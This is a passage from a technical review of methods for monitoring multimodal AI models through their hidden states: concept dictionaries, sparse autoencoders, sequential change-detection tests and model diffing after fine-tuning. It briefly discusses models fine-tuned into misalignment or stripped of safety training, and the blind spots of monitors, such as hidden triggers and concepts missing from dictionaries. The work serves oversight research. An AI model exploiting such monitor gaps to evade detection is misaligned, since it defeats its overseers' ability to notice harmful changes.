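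The true effect of the images may be smaller than these gaps. The two sets contain different questions, which may account for some of the difference. The judge's instructions also counted misdescribing the picture as misalignment, so answers about images could be judged misaligned for an additional reason. One fine-tuned model responded to an ordinary photograph by describing a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and scored 95. That error may show damaged vision more than harmful intent.

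Other choices raise the scores on both sets. The judge's instructions were to pick the higher range when in doubt. Counting only the worst answer also raises scores substantially. If each of three answers has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Gulati and Raval report that averaging the three answers gives the same trend across ranks. Their paper gives 39.12, with the same margin of error, for both rank 8 and a training mix with only 10% harmful data, so one of these may be a copying error. The comparison at rank 128 doesn't depend on this figure, but all of these results come from one small model.

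A team building its own test set could isolate the effect of images by asking each question in three forms: with its photograph, with a written description instead, and with an unrelated photograph. The set should also contain images unlike those in the fine-tuning data, because developers are least likely to look for side effects on unrelated inputs. Text-only prompts are still useful, since a reading that changes with images but not with text is a first clue about where to look.

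### Which layers and tokens to read

A model with 32 layers and 256 image tokens has thousands of hidden states per image, and researchers have chosen different ones to read. Gulati and Raval read the final token at layers including the 20th and 32nd of 34, and found that about ten directions held most of the variation. Khayatan and colleagues typically read one layer, at the position where the model produces a particular word such as "dog". Amjith and colleagues, who measured the spread of a hidden preference, averaged over many tokens and layers.

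The right position to read depends on what the monitor is for. Image tokens are a natural place to check whether the model still represents a bus in the image. They contain no information about a question that comes after the image, so a monitor for harmful questions has to read a later position, commonly the last one before the answer.

If the team reads hidden states at a word the model generates, such as "bus", the sample will leave out any photographs where fine-tuning has stopped the model from writing that word. These are the photographs the team most needs to see. One solution is to feed both models the same written caption, so that both have a hidden state at the same word.

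Averaging a score over tokens makes some changes easier to detect and hides others. Suppose the bus covers 10 of the 256 image tokens and fine-tuning lowers the "bus" score by 2 at each of them. The average over the image falls by only 10 × 2/256, or about 0.08. The highest score among the tokens would fall by about 2, but it is also more sensitive to one noisy token. If fine-tuning instead shifts every token by the same amount, as in the experiment by Amjith and colleagues, the average keeps the whole shift and reduces the noise.

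A more sensitive reading isn't necessarily more useful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in ten ways, such as blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths, and monitored two classifiers. Tests on the classifiers' internal representations raised an alarm 97% of the time, compared with 52% for tests on their output scores.

Some internal changes have no consequences at all. The last step in these classifiers multiplies 1,024 internal numbers by a matrix W to produce 18 scores, so there are more than 1,000 independent directions δ for which Wδ = 0. Moving the internal numbers h along any of them leaves the scores as they were:

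W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh

Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind, and the internal monitor flagged all six while the output monitor flagged none. The shift in average output probability best predicted how much an altered image would worsen the classifiers' probability estimates, and neither internal measure beat a simple baseline. For two other measures of harm, however, an internal reading was the best predictor.

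This exact construction wouldn't work on a language model's final hidden state, because the unembedding matrix typically produces many more scores than the state has numbers. But a large internal change can still leave every word of the answer the same. It makes sense to record the outputs alongside the hidden states from the start, so the team can check whether the change that triggered an internal alarm had any visible effect.

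Storage limits how much a team can keep. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB. For all 32 layers and 256 image tokens,

32 × 256 × 4,096 × 2 = 67,108,864 bytes, or about 67 MB per image

Storing the full activations for a test set of 10,000 images would take about 670 GB, while storing one layer at one token would take 82 MB. For the service with 10 million requests a day, assuming one image per request, these rise to 670 TB and 82 GB a day. Storing the average across image tokens at every layer is a compromise that takes about 262 KB per image.

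Storing only concept scores takes even less space, but the team can't score a concept that it thinks of later. This hardly matters for fixed test images, because the developer can rerun the saved models. It may matter a lot for live requests if the provider deletes users' images for privacy. A sensible approach would be to read every layer once on the test set, pick a few that respond to the concepts of interest, and store readings from only those layers during live use.

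### Repeated looks and false alarms

Suppose the team tests every day whether that day's photographs differ from the reference set, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If nothing ever changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

A test that seems strict will probably raise a false alarm within a month. With 100 concepts monitored at 32 layers, such tests would raise about 160 false alarms a day.

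The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.17% on each of the 30 days brings the chance of a false alarm over the month back to about 5%. But monitoring has no last day, so there is no fixed number of tests to divide by, and such a strict daily test would miss small changes. Pooling all the data so far and testing again each day doesn't solve the problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

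Rerunning a fixed set of images mostly avoids this problem. An unchanged model gives the same hidden states for the same inputs, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines, so repeating the run adds no new chance of error. The problem arises when each check adds new random variation, from fresh live images or randomly sampled answers.

Richter and colleagues offered an early remedy for language models. Their test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each new prompt goes to both the reference model and the current one, and a scoring function rates the two answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, then places the bet. With b for the score of the reference model's answer and b′ for that of the current model's, the wealth W becomes

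W(new) = W(old) × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Leaving ε aside for now, if the network gives 0.08 for the reference answer and −0.02 for the current one, wealth grows by 10%. If the models behave alike, there is no difference to exploit, so expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The team can therefore check wealth after every prompt and raise the alarm at 20 with a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%. If a real change makes wealth grow by a steady 1% per prompt, the alarm comes after about 300 prompts. At 5% per prompt, it comes after about 60.

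The number ε is a tolerance. Dividing by e^ε slightly reduces the bettor's wealth on each prompt, so changes too small to offset the reduction don't build up to an alarm. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the distance they had measured between a model and the same model with different sampling settings.

They tested the method on three text-only models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten versions during the process. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks and compared the results with a version that someone else had trained to refuse less. The most toxic model was one trained on a mix of tasks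 that included describing code in words and detecting stereotypes.

Richter and colleagues caution that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off. It also needs a reliable score for the behaviour, and some behaviours, such as deception, don't have one yet. They scored only outputs, but a concept score rescaled to between 0 and 1 could presumably replace the toxicity score.

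Because that test runs every prompt through two models, it detects a changed model and not changed inputs. Later work covers a single live stream. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the second model with a small calibration set of examples from before any change. At each step, the method uses past data to guess what has changed, for instance that more birds have yellow bills. It turns this guess into a scoring function and computes r, the new item's score minus the average score of the calibration set. The running evidence E then becomes

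E(new) = (1 + E(old)) × (1 + λr)

where λ sets the size of the bet. The added 1 lets a new bet start at every step, since the change could begin at any time. While nothing changes, r averages about zero and E grows by about 1 per item, so it takes on average at least 10,000 items to reach a threshold of 10,000. This is a different guarantee from a 5% limit. A false alarm will come eventually, and the team chooses how long to wait for one on average. With 1,000 sampled photographs a day, a threshold of 30,000 means roughly one false alarm a month. In theory the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes large, but in the experiments 30 examples were enough.

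Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of representing the data. The first was embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a separate model. The second was features extracted from those embeddings by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list as a few active features. The third was yes-or-no concepts proposed by a language model. In a test on bird photographs, they raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64%. Embeddings and concepts together detected this change fastest, followed by concepts alone.

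The order was different for clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, where a known model update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The combination and the embeddings alone were fastest, and named concepts were slower. The hospital's AI team still found the named concepts more useful because they pointed to what had changed. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or delete unnecessary material.

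## Turning hidden states into named concepts

The hospital study started from concepts that a language model had already put into words. With hidden states, an algorithm first finds directions in the numbers, and someone then has to work out what each direction means. Parekh and colleagues developed CoX-LMM, a way to do this for large multimodal models.

### From photographs of dogs to a matrix

CoX-LMM builds a separate concept dictionary for each word. The main experiments used DePALM, the captioning model with 10 image tokens described earlier, and COCO, a public collection with about 120,000 training photographs, each with five human captions. For the word "dog", the researchers kept the photographs where both the model's caption and a human caption contained "dog", which left 3,693. They took one hidden state from each photograph, at layer 31 of 32, at the position where the model first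 produced "dog". If a name had several tokens, such as "traffic light", they used the last one.

Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Side by side, they form a matrix Z with 4,096 rows and 3,693 columns, one column per photograph. The method then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to Z:

Z ≈ UV

U has 20 columns, one for each concept direction. V has 20 rows and one column per photograph. Its entries, called activations here, measure how strongly each concept is present in each photograph. So these 20 directions, mixed in different amounts, have to account for everything the model represents about 3,693 dogs.

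Many pairs of U and V would fit about equally well, so the result depends on what else the method requires. Parekh and colleagues used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or Semi-NMF:

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0 and ‖uₖ‖ ≤ 1 for every concept k

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the activations, which pushes weak ones to zero. Suppose λ = 1 and two concepts, "long hair" and "running", are at right angles and each have length 1. If a hidden state extends 3.0 units along "long hair" and 0.4 along "running", the best activations are 2.5 and 0, because the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each and they can't go below zero. Under the condition V ≥ 0, a photograph can contain some "long hair" or none, but not a negative amount. Without the limit on the length of uₖ, the algorithm could reduce the penalty by making the concepts longer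 and the activations smaller.

To read a new photograph, the team keeps U fixed and solves the same problem for that photograph's activations alone.

Two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and K-means, differ only in the conditions they impose. PCA requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another and allows negative activations. K-means assigns each photograph exactly one concept, so it can't label a dog as both brown and running.

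Using 20 concepts was a compromise. This was generally the smallest number that at least halved the reconstruction error compared with using no concepts. Larger dictionaries also worked, but they leave more concepts for someone to look through.

### Naming by images and words

The researchers named each concept with both photographs and words. They chose the five photographs with the highest activations for the concept. To find the words, they multiplied the concept by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, took the 15 highest-scoring tokens and kept the meaningful English words of three letters or more. For "dog", the concepts included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, dogs with cats, and hot dogs.

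The words are useful only in the deeper layers. Before about layer 20 of 32, they matched the photographs no better than random words did, although the photographs often formed sensible groups. A monitor that reads layer 10 would therefore have to name concepts from the images.

To test the dictionaries, Parekh and colleagues took photographs that had played no part in building them, found the strongest concept in each and checked whether its words fitted the picture. They measured the fit with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also measured how many words the concepts of one dictionary had in common. These are the averages over 30 nouns:

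| Method | CLIPScore (higher is better) | Words shared between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.547 | 5% |
| K-means | 0.637 | 45% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 16% |

Random words scored 0.516 and the human captions 0.763, with Semi-NMF slightly below the midpoint. Semi-NMF also scored well above random words on BERTScore, which compares sentences built from the words with the human captions, for the nouns the researchers tested. CLIP was also DePALM's visual encoder, which might have biased the scores towards its own features, but the scores were similar with two other encoders. The method also worked on LLaVA.

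A much cruder method, which took the 20 longest hidden states as the concepts, reached a CLIPScore of 0.626. The factorisation therefore adds little to the fit between words and pictures. It mainly makes the concepts more distinct, since the cruder method's concepts shared 44% of their words. A monitor needs distinct concepts because, if one "dog" concept rises while another with nearly the same words falls, nobody can tell what has changed.

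Parekh and colleagues also checked by hand whether four of the "dog" concepts responded only to what their names described. They labelled about 160 test photographs and, for each concept, counted how many of those that activated it above half its maximum matched its name. All of them did for "hot dog", 93% for "black dog", 76% for "brown dog" and 50% for "bulldog". The bulldog concept also responded to toy dogs, which were visible among its five photographs. The brown dog concept sometimes responded to dark dogs, which a reader could not have predicted from its photographs or words.

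### Sparse autoencoders

A company that wants to monitor thousands of subjects can't easily build a dictionary for each word. A sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary for all of them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, attached one to layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For a hidden state x, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂))

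x̂ = W₂z + b₃

W₁ gives every feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. If four features score 3.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.5, and k is 2, then z is (3.1, 0, 0, 1.5). W₂ contains one direction per feature, like the columns of U. Multiplying W₂ by z scales each direction by its feature's score and adds the results to give x̂, the rebuilt hidden state. The b terms are offsets. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and the offsets until x̂ is close to x, with an extra term that encourages every feature to be active at least some of the time.

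Some versions replace the fixed k with a penalty on activations. *SAE-V* (2025) minimises the reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₁, the same penalty as in Semi-NMF, and *SAE++* (2026) also uses a sparsity penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder has broader coverage than Semi-NMF. It has 131,072 features, of which 256 are active at any token, and it works on both image and text tokens without the model first having to produce a particular word. It is also better suited to live use because it computes the activations in one step, whereas Semi-NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for each photograph.

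Zhang and colleagues' method takes much more computation to train than CoX-LMM. It used about 779,000 samples of images and text, while CoX-LMM used 3,693 photographs for the word "dog". With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, its two matrices hold about 1.07 billion weights, about an eighth as many as the language model. CoX-LMM took 10 to 15 minutes per word on one graphics processor for DePALM, and about 90 minutes for LLaVA.

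Naming 131,072 features by hand is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues automated it. They ran 46,684 images through the model and found the five that activated each feature most. They blacked out the parts of each image where the feature was inactive and asked a larger multimodal model what the remaining parts had in common. GPT-4o judged that 89% of the names fitted the areas where the feature was active. Human experts checked 60 names and judged that 75% fitted, with a range of 60% to 95% depending on the kind of concept. The human figure seems more reliable, though with only 60 names it could be off by about 11 points either way. At that rate, about 25 of the labels on a dashboard of 100 such features would be wrong.

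A feature's name may fit the images that activate it and still be too narrow. One feature responded to pictures of chairs, but when the researchers set it to a high value, the model wrote a story about a chairman. The decoded words in CoX-LMM offer another way to notice such double meanings.

A fitting name also doesn't show that the feature affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a plain white picture, asked what it saw, and set 100 object features to high values, one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer. This was a small test with one picture, and a feature might matter more in a real scene.

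### How pure are the features?

Liao, Yang and Wei (July 2026) compared the same features on images and on text in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained autoencoders on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, collected the image regions and text passages that most activated each feature, and measured how similar these were to each other. At layer 15, features that responded to both kinds of input had similarity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The gap was almost the same at the other three layers.

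Each score is the average similarity between vectors that a separate encoder, SigLIP 2, produced from the regions or passages, not a percentage of correct activations. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that scores of this type depend heavily on the encoder. Across a general collection of photographs, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with another encoder, DINOv3. A purity score of 0.5 could therefore be no better than average for two images from that collection with CLIP, but far above average with DINOv3. They propose a score that needs no outside encoder and is based on whether the images that activate a feature also activate the same other features.

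They didn't test whether SigLIP 2 gives two unrelated passages a higher similarity than two unrelated image regions. If it does, text would score higher even with equally pure features, so part of the gap between 0.492 and 0.869 may come from the measurement. The measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the impurity is visible in individual images. The standard autoencoder's best feature for a park bench also covered grass, and its best feature for a hat also covered patches of a black suit.

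A feature may also mean one thing in images and another in text. Liao and colleagues had language models separately summarise what each feature responded to in images and in text, then compare the summaries. At layer 15, the summaries matched for only 32% of the features that responded to both. Even in an improved autoencoder, one feature responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found more encouraging evidence in LLaVA 1.5. For most of the object classes it examined, some of the most active features were the same for images and text. But this was a preliminary look at a few examples, and a feature can be active for both a picture and a word without having one clear meaning.

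An impure feature can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose a feature named "knife" is active in 100 of 10,000 test photographs, 50 with knives and 50 with other shiny metal. If fine-tuning removes the model's response to knives, the share of photographs that activate the feature only halves, from 1% to 0.5%. If users start to upload more pictures of kitchen taps, the share rises even though they upload no more pictures of knives. A team can estimate how impure a feature is by checking a random sample of the inputs that activate it, since the five strongest examples usually make it look purer than it is. The team should do this separately for images and text, and probably set separate thresholds.

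Better methods can name more features, but the names may still be wrong. Liao and colleagues had one model describe each highlighted region and a second find what the descriptions had in common. At layer 5, this produced a name for 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% when a single model did both steps at once.

Liao and colleagues also changed the autoencoder's training to group neighbouring, related patches into regions, penalise features that are active in many regions, and encourage patches in the same region to share features. At layer 15, this raised image purity from 0.492 to 0.518 and the share of matching summaries from 32% to 35%. However, the share of named features that responded to both images and text fell from 68% to 40%, and features that responded only to images became slightly less pure. The improvement is modest, and checking is still necessary.

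### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and changing the seed can change the features even if the model and data stay the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a text-only model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

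At that rate, a team that trained a new autoencoder after each update could find about 4,100 of its 16,384 features missing even if the update had changed nothing. The saved reference should therefore include the dictionary as well as the model.

The features that fail to reappear are mostly less important. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words. Removing them did less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. They weren't random noise, because the unstable features in each run together covered much the same region of the space of hidden states. However, each run divided that region differently. A monitor could track the whole region, but it would then lose the names of the separate features.

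The researchers also built a steadier dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing duplicates and starting a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief training, this autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states almost as well as a standard one. The method takes several times as much computation as standard training, but it seems worthwhile for features that can set off an alarm.

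More training data helps too, and may be needed even when reconstruction error is low. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens, using text-only models. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of features closely matched one in the reference, rising to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Some of the looser matches had unrelated meanings. For example, a feature for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

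Features with similar directions can have different effects on a model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matching features from different seeds on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from every token, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. At the layer with the 12% pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the reading and writing directions still failed.

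The reason is that two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Let c be the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ the similarity of the activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The relative squared difference between what the two features add to the hidden states is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

With equal strengths (r = 1), c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.95, this value is about 0.20, within Li's limit of 0.25. If ρ is 0.7 and the directions are just as close, the value is 0.67, which exceeds the limit. This calculation correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs, and a team can do it without running the later layers.

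Li trained each autoencoder on 4,000 images, which contain at most about a million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' findings about data suggest that larger autoencoders for commercial models may agree better, but this needs testing. A shared name is not enough evidence that two teams are monitoring the same feature.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

A monitor can't detect a concept that its dictionary lacks. CoX-LMM's gaps come from how it selects photographs. If nobody has built a dictionary for "knife", the monitor has no knife concepts. The "dog" dictionary also leaves out every photograph where the model wrote "dog" but no human did, which are the cases where the model may have imagined a dog. If the model imagines a dog in live use, the monitor will still describe the hidden state in terms of long hair and brown fur, because those are the only kinds of concepts it has.

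A sparse autoencoder misses far fewer concepts, but it can learn only from what is in its training data, and a concept it has learned may still have no name. Zhang and colleagues reported results for 5,000 features, under 4% of the total, and warned that they may have wrongly classed some features as inactive because their image collection was too small.

One partial safeguard is to record the part of each hidden state that the dictionary can't rebuild. Suppose the dictionary contains only the "bus" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The street photograph from earlier has the hidden state (2, 3, 7), so its bus score is 3.6, the rebuilt state is (2.16, 2.88, 0), and the remainder is (−0.16, 0.12, 7), with a length of about 7. If fine-tuning raises the last number in the hidden state from 7 to 12, the bus score stays at 3.6, but the length of the remainder grows to about 12. The team can then tell that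 something outside its dictionary has changed, but can't tell which concept it corresponds to.

This works less well in practice than in three dimensions. With 20 concepts per word, as much as half of the squared error is left over from the start, so a small new concept could go unnoticed. Liao and colleagues' autoencoders account for more than 99% of the variation in the hidden states, but they have so many features that an unfamiliar concept may be represented as an odd mixture of familiar ones, leaving almost no remainder. In that case, unusual combinations of features may be a better sign of a new concept than the remainder, but this would need testing.

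When the team can already describe a danger, such as requests for help with weapons, it is safer to collect labelled examples and train a probe for it than to rely on an algorithm having found the right concept. The team can then use the dictionary to look for changes that nobody thought to label.

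## Measuring which concepts fine-tuning has changed

A dictionary describes one version of a model. After a developer fine-tunes that version, someone has to work out which of the old concepts survived and what happened to the others. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who can approve an update by reviewing the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. Hidden states aren't divided into lines, so each method needs a rule for what counts as the same concept in two models.

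Two methods measure which concepts fine-tuning has changed in large multimodal models. Khayatan and colleagues learn a small set of concepts separately from the original and fine-tuned models, then match the two sets. MMDiff, published in August 2026, continues training one large dictionary of features on the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so each feature keeps its number.

### Matching old concepts with new ones

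For each photograph, Khayatan and colleagues took LLaVA's hidden state at a chosen word, such as "bus", before and after fine-tuning. According to the first version of their paper, they used only photographs where the word appeared in the reference caption and in both models' answers. They then used k-means to sort each model's hidden states into groups, usually 20, and treated the average of each group as a concept. Semi-NMF would have given more distinct concepts, but averages are simpler to add and subtract.

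The result is two sets of 20 concepts in no common order. Khayatan and colleagues paired each old concept with the new concept that had the highest cosine similarity to it. Two old concepts can be paired with the same new one, which may leave another new concept unpaired. When they needed to pair every new concept, they used one-to-one matching, which maximises the total similarity.

Suppose old concepts A and B have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with new concept X, and 0.40 and 0.50 with new concept Y. Matching each old concept to its closest new one pairs both with X and leaves Y unmatched. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y, because 0.95 + 0.50 is more than 0.40 + 0.90. The low cosine of 0.50 then shows that Y has no close predecessor. A monitoring team would benefit from running both methods, since a concept with no close predecessor may be the one it most needs to see.

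Cosines say nothing about meaning, so Khayatan and colleagues also compared the words they decoded from each concept:

word overlap = 100 × (words the two concepts share) / (words for the old concept)

The word overlap between an old and a new concept needs a baseline. In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, K-means concepts for the same noun shared 45% of their words, so a 45% overlap between an old and a new "bus" concept may show only that both concern buses. K-means also starts from random groups, so its results can differ between runs on the same model. A team could run it twice on the unchanged model and treat the overlap between the two runs as the most to expect when nothing has changed.

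### The shift vector

Matching shows that a concept has moved but not how the hidden states of its photographs moved. The concept shift vector measures this as the average of b − a over the photographs that belong to the old concept, where a is a photograph's hidden state in the original model and b is its hidden state in the fine-tuned one. Adding this vector to the old concept gives the shifted concept.

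Suppose an old concept is (1, 0) and contains two photographs, whose hidden states move by (0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). The mean shift is (0.1, 0.5), so the shifted concept is (1.1, 0.5). If the matching concept in the fine-tuned model is (1, 0.6), the cosines are

original concept: (1 × 1 + 0 × 0.6) / (1 × 1.166) = 0.86

shifted concept: (1.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (1.208 × 1.166) = 0.99

Khayatan and colleagues call this improvement recovery and express it as a share of the original cosine. Here it is about 16%.

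The term can suggest more than the calculation delivers. A K-means concept is the average of its photographs' original hidden states. Adding the average change therefore gives the average of the same photographs' hidden states in the fine-tuned model:

average(a) + average(b − a) = average(b)

So calculating a shift vector requires running the fine-tuned model. Recovery measures whether photographs that formed one group before fine-tuning still form a group afterwards. This also explains why adding the shift at full size worked best, or nearly so, when Khayatan and colleagues tried multiples of it from 0 to 2.

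Recovery is still useful for monitoring. If it is high, the group has moved as a whole, and one vector describes the change. If it is low, fine-tuning has probably split the group or merged parts of it with others, and someone should look at the photographs.

Averaging can also hide shifts within a concept. If half the photographs in a concept shift by (0, 0.5) and the other half by (0, −0.5), the mean shift is zero and the concept appears unchanged. Recording the average length of the individual shifts, here 0.5, would reveal them.

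### Fine-tuning on places, colours and sentiments

Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned the language-model part of LLaVA with LoRA on three subsets of Visual Genome, a public collection of described images. They selected the samples by keyword, taking about 27,000 that mentioned places, 21,000 that mentioned colours and 5,000 that mentioned sentiments. All three specialisations are harmless, and their subjects are known, so it is possible to check whether the method finds the right change.

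In the version fine-tuned on places, the words for some concepts shifted toward places. Before fine-tuning, the words for the "person" concepts included "player", "professional" and "tennis". Afterwards they included "library", "school", "forest" and "ocean". The words for the "bus" concepts came to include "district" and "crossing", although neither was a keyword used to select the training data.

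Fine-tuning changed some concepts much more than others. Some became more specialised but kept their subject. For example, a concept with the words "view", "city", "black" and "street" matched a new one with "building", "tall", "city" and "street". Others were barely recognisable. The closest match for a concept with "large", "shot", "middle" and "photograph" was one with "zoo", "bunch", "green" and "forest". Khayatan and colleagues suggest that the three fine-tunings may have differed because of the size and complexity of the training set, or its similarity to the original data.

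They also followed the "dog" concepts during training, in a smaller captioning model with fewer image tokens. The concepts' similarity to the originals kept falling as training went on, though two that represented hot dogs changed less than the rest. A developer who saves checkpoints could plot the same measure and see roughly when a concept began to change, which a comparison of the first and last versions can't show.

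Khayatan and colleagues measured recovery for 14 words, such as "dog" and "traffic light", with 20 concepts each. In all three fine-tunings, most shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned concepts than the original concepts did. For five example concepts, cosine similarity with the fine-tuned concept rose from 0.60–0.72 to 0.90–0.99. Recovery was better in deeper layers, and the number of concepts made little difference.

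Recovery also tended to be higher when the photographs in a concept moved in similar directions. The correlation was 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments, so agreement among the shifts accounts for only about 20% to 42% of the variation in recovery. Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes concepts are straight directions, and suggest better measures of similarity and better matching might help.

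Reading activations at a generated word also leaves out the photographs for which the fine-tuned model no longer writes that word. A monitoring team should count these photographs and report the number beside the concept shifts.

### Continuing a dictionary's training

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) compares a text-only language model with the multimodal model built from it. MMDiff therefore measures what the language half learned when it began to receive images, which is a much larger change than a routine update. The same steps should work on two versions of a multimodal model, but most of the results below don't test that.

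Batra and colleagues take a sparse autoencoder that other researchers trained on the text-only model and continue training it on the multimodal model's hidden states, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because the autoencoder starts from its earlier weights instead of random numbers (a warm start), feature 387 after this training should be an updated version of feature 387 before it, so the features don't need to be matched between the two versions.

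Features almost always kept their numbers. In PaliGemma 2, no feature best matched one with a different number in the original dictionary. When Batra and colleagues repeated the training on eight layers with another random seed, only 0.44% of features did. Features were far less stable in the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained from random starts, where about a quarter failed to reappear.

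This training counts only errors at text tokens. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of LLaVA-MORE alone, compared this with training on image tokens and on all tokens. Training on text tokens left 0.5% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, against 3.2% for all tokens and 3.7% for image tokens. Training on image tokens also rotated the features much further in the early layers, which would have made the numbering less reliable. The disadvantage of using only text tokens is that the dictionary captures what is in an image only once that information has reached the text positions.

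Each feature has a direction in the autoencoder's second matrix, the decoder. The decoder cosine is the cosine between a feature's old and new directions. If the "bus" direction turns from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), its decoder cosine is 0.85. MMDiff takes the quarter of features with the lowest cosines and keeps those that are active when the model answers questions about images. Batra and colleagues call these remaining features the adapted set. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off for the lowest quarter was a cosine of 0.881.

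This rule would be unreliable for routine updates, because a quarter of the features always fall in the lowest quarter, even if the update changed nothing. The adapted set in PaliGemma 2 contains about 20% of all features. In a separate check with different criteria, Batra and colleagues classed 96.4% of features as preserved, 3.4% as turned and 0.2% as new. Most of the adapted set must therefore have changed only slightly.

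Some of that change may be noise from training the dictionary. About 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs with different seeds, even though the model was the same. The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues report in detail were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98. For monitoring, it would be better to continue training the dictionary on the unchanged model with the same data, measure the cosines that result, and set a fixed cut-off below them.

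### From changed features to spatial ones

An adapted set of 85,000 features is too large for anyone to read, so MMDiff narrows it to a chosen subject. For spatial relations, Batra and colleagues took a public set of questions about images and picked out those with words such as "left", "above" and "behind". They then measured the share of tokens at which each feature was active in these questions and in the full set, a comparison they call contrastive firing. They kept a feature only if its share was at least 5 percentage points higher in the spatial questions than in the full set and its odds of being active were at least three times as high.

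Suppose a feature is active at 2% of tokens in ordinary questions and 10% in spatial ones. The share rises by 8 points and the odds ratio is (10/90) / (2/98), or 5.4, so the feature passes. A feature that goes from 0.1% to 1% has an odds ratio of about 10, but it fails because its share rises by only 0.9 points, below the 5-point limit. This is sensible for common subjects such as "left of". But a feature for a rare danger could fail in the same way, so a safety team would probably have to lower the limit.

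A feature may pass because it responds to the word "left" in the question and not to anything in the picture. To remove such features, Batra and colleagues kept the images but replaced the questions with neutral instructions, such as "Describe how the items are arranged." They kept the features that stayed active, about 60% of the spatial candidates. The instructions don't name directions, but several still ask about layout or position, so a feature that responds to spatial language in general could pass this filter.

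| | LLaVA-MORE | PaliGemma 2 | InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Features in all layers | about 1.05 million | about 426,000 | about 918,000 |
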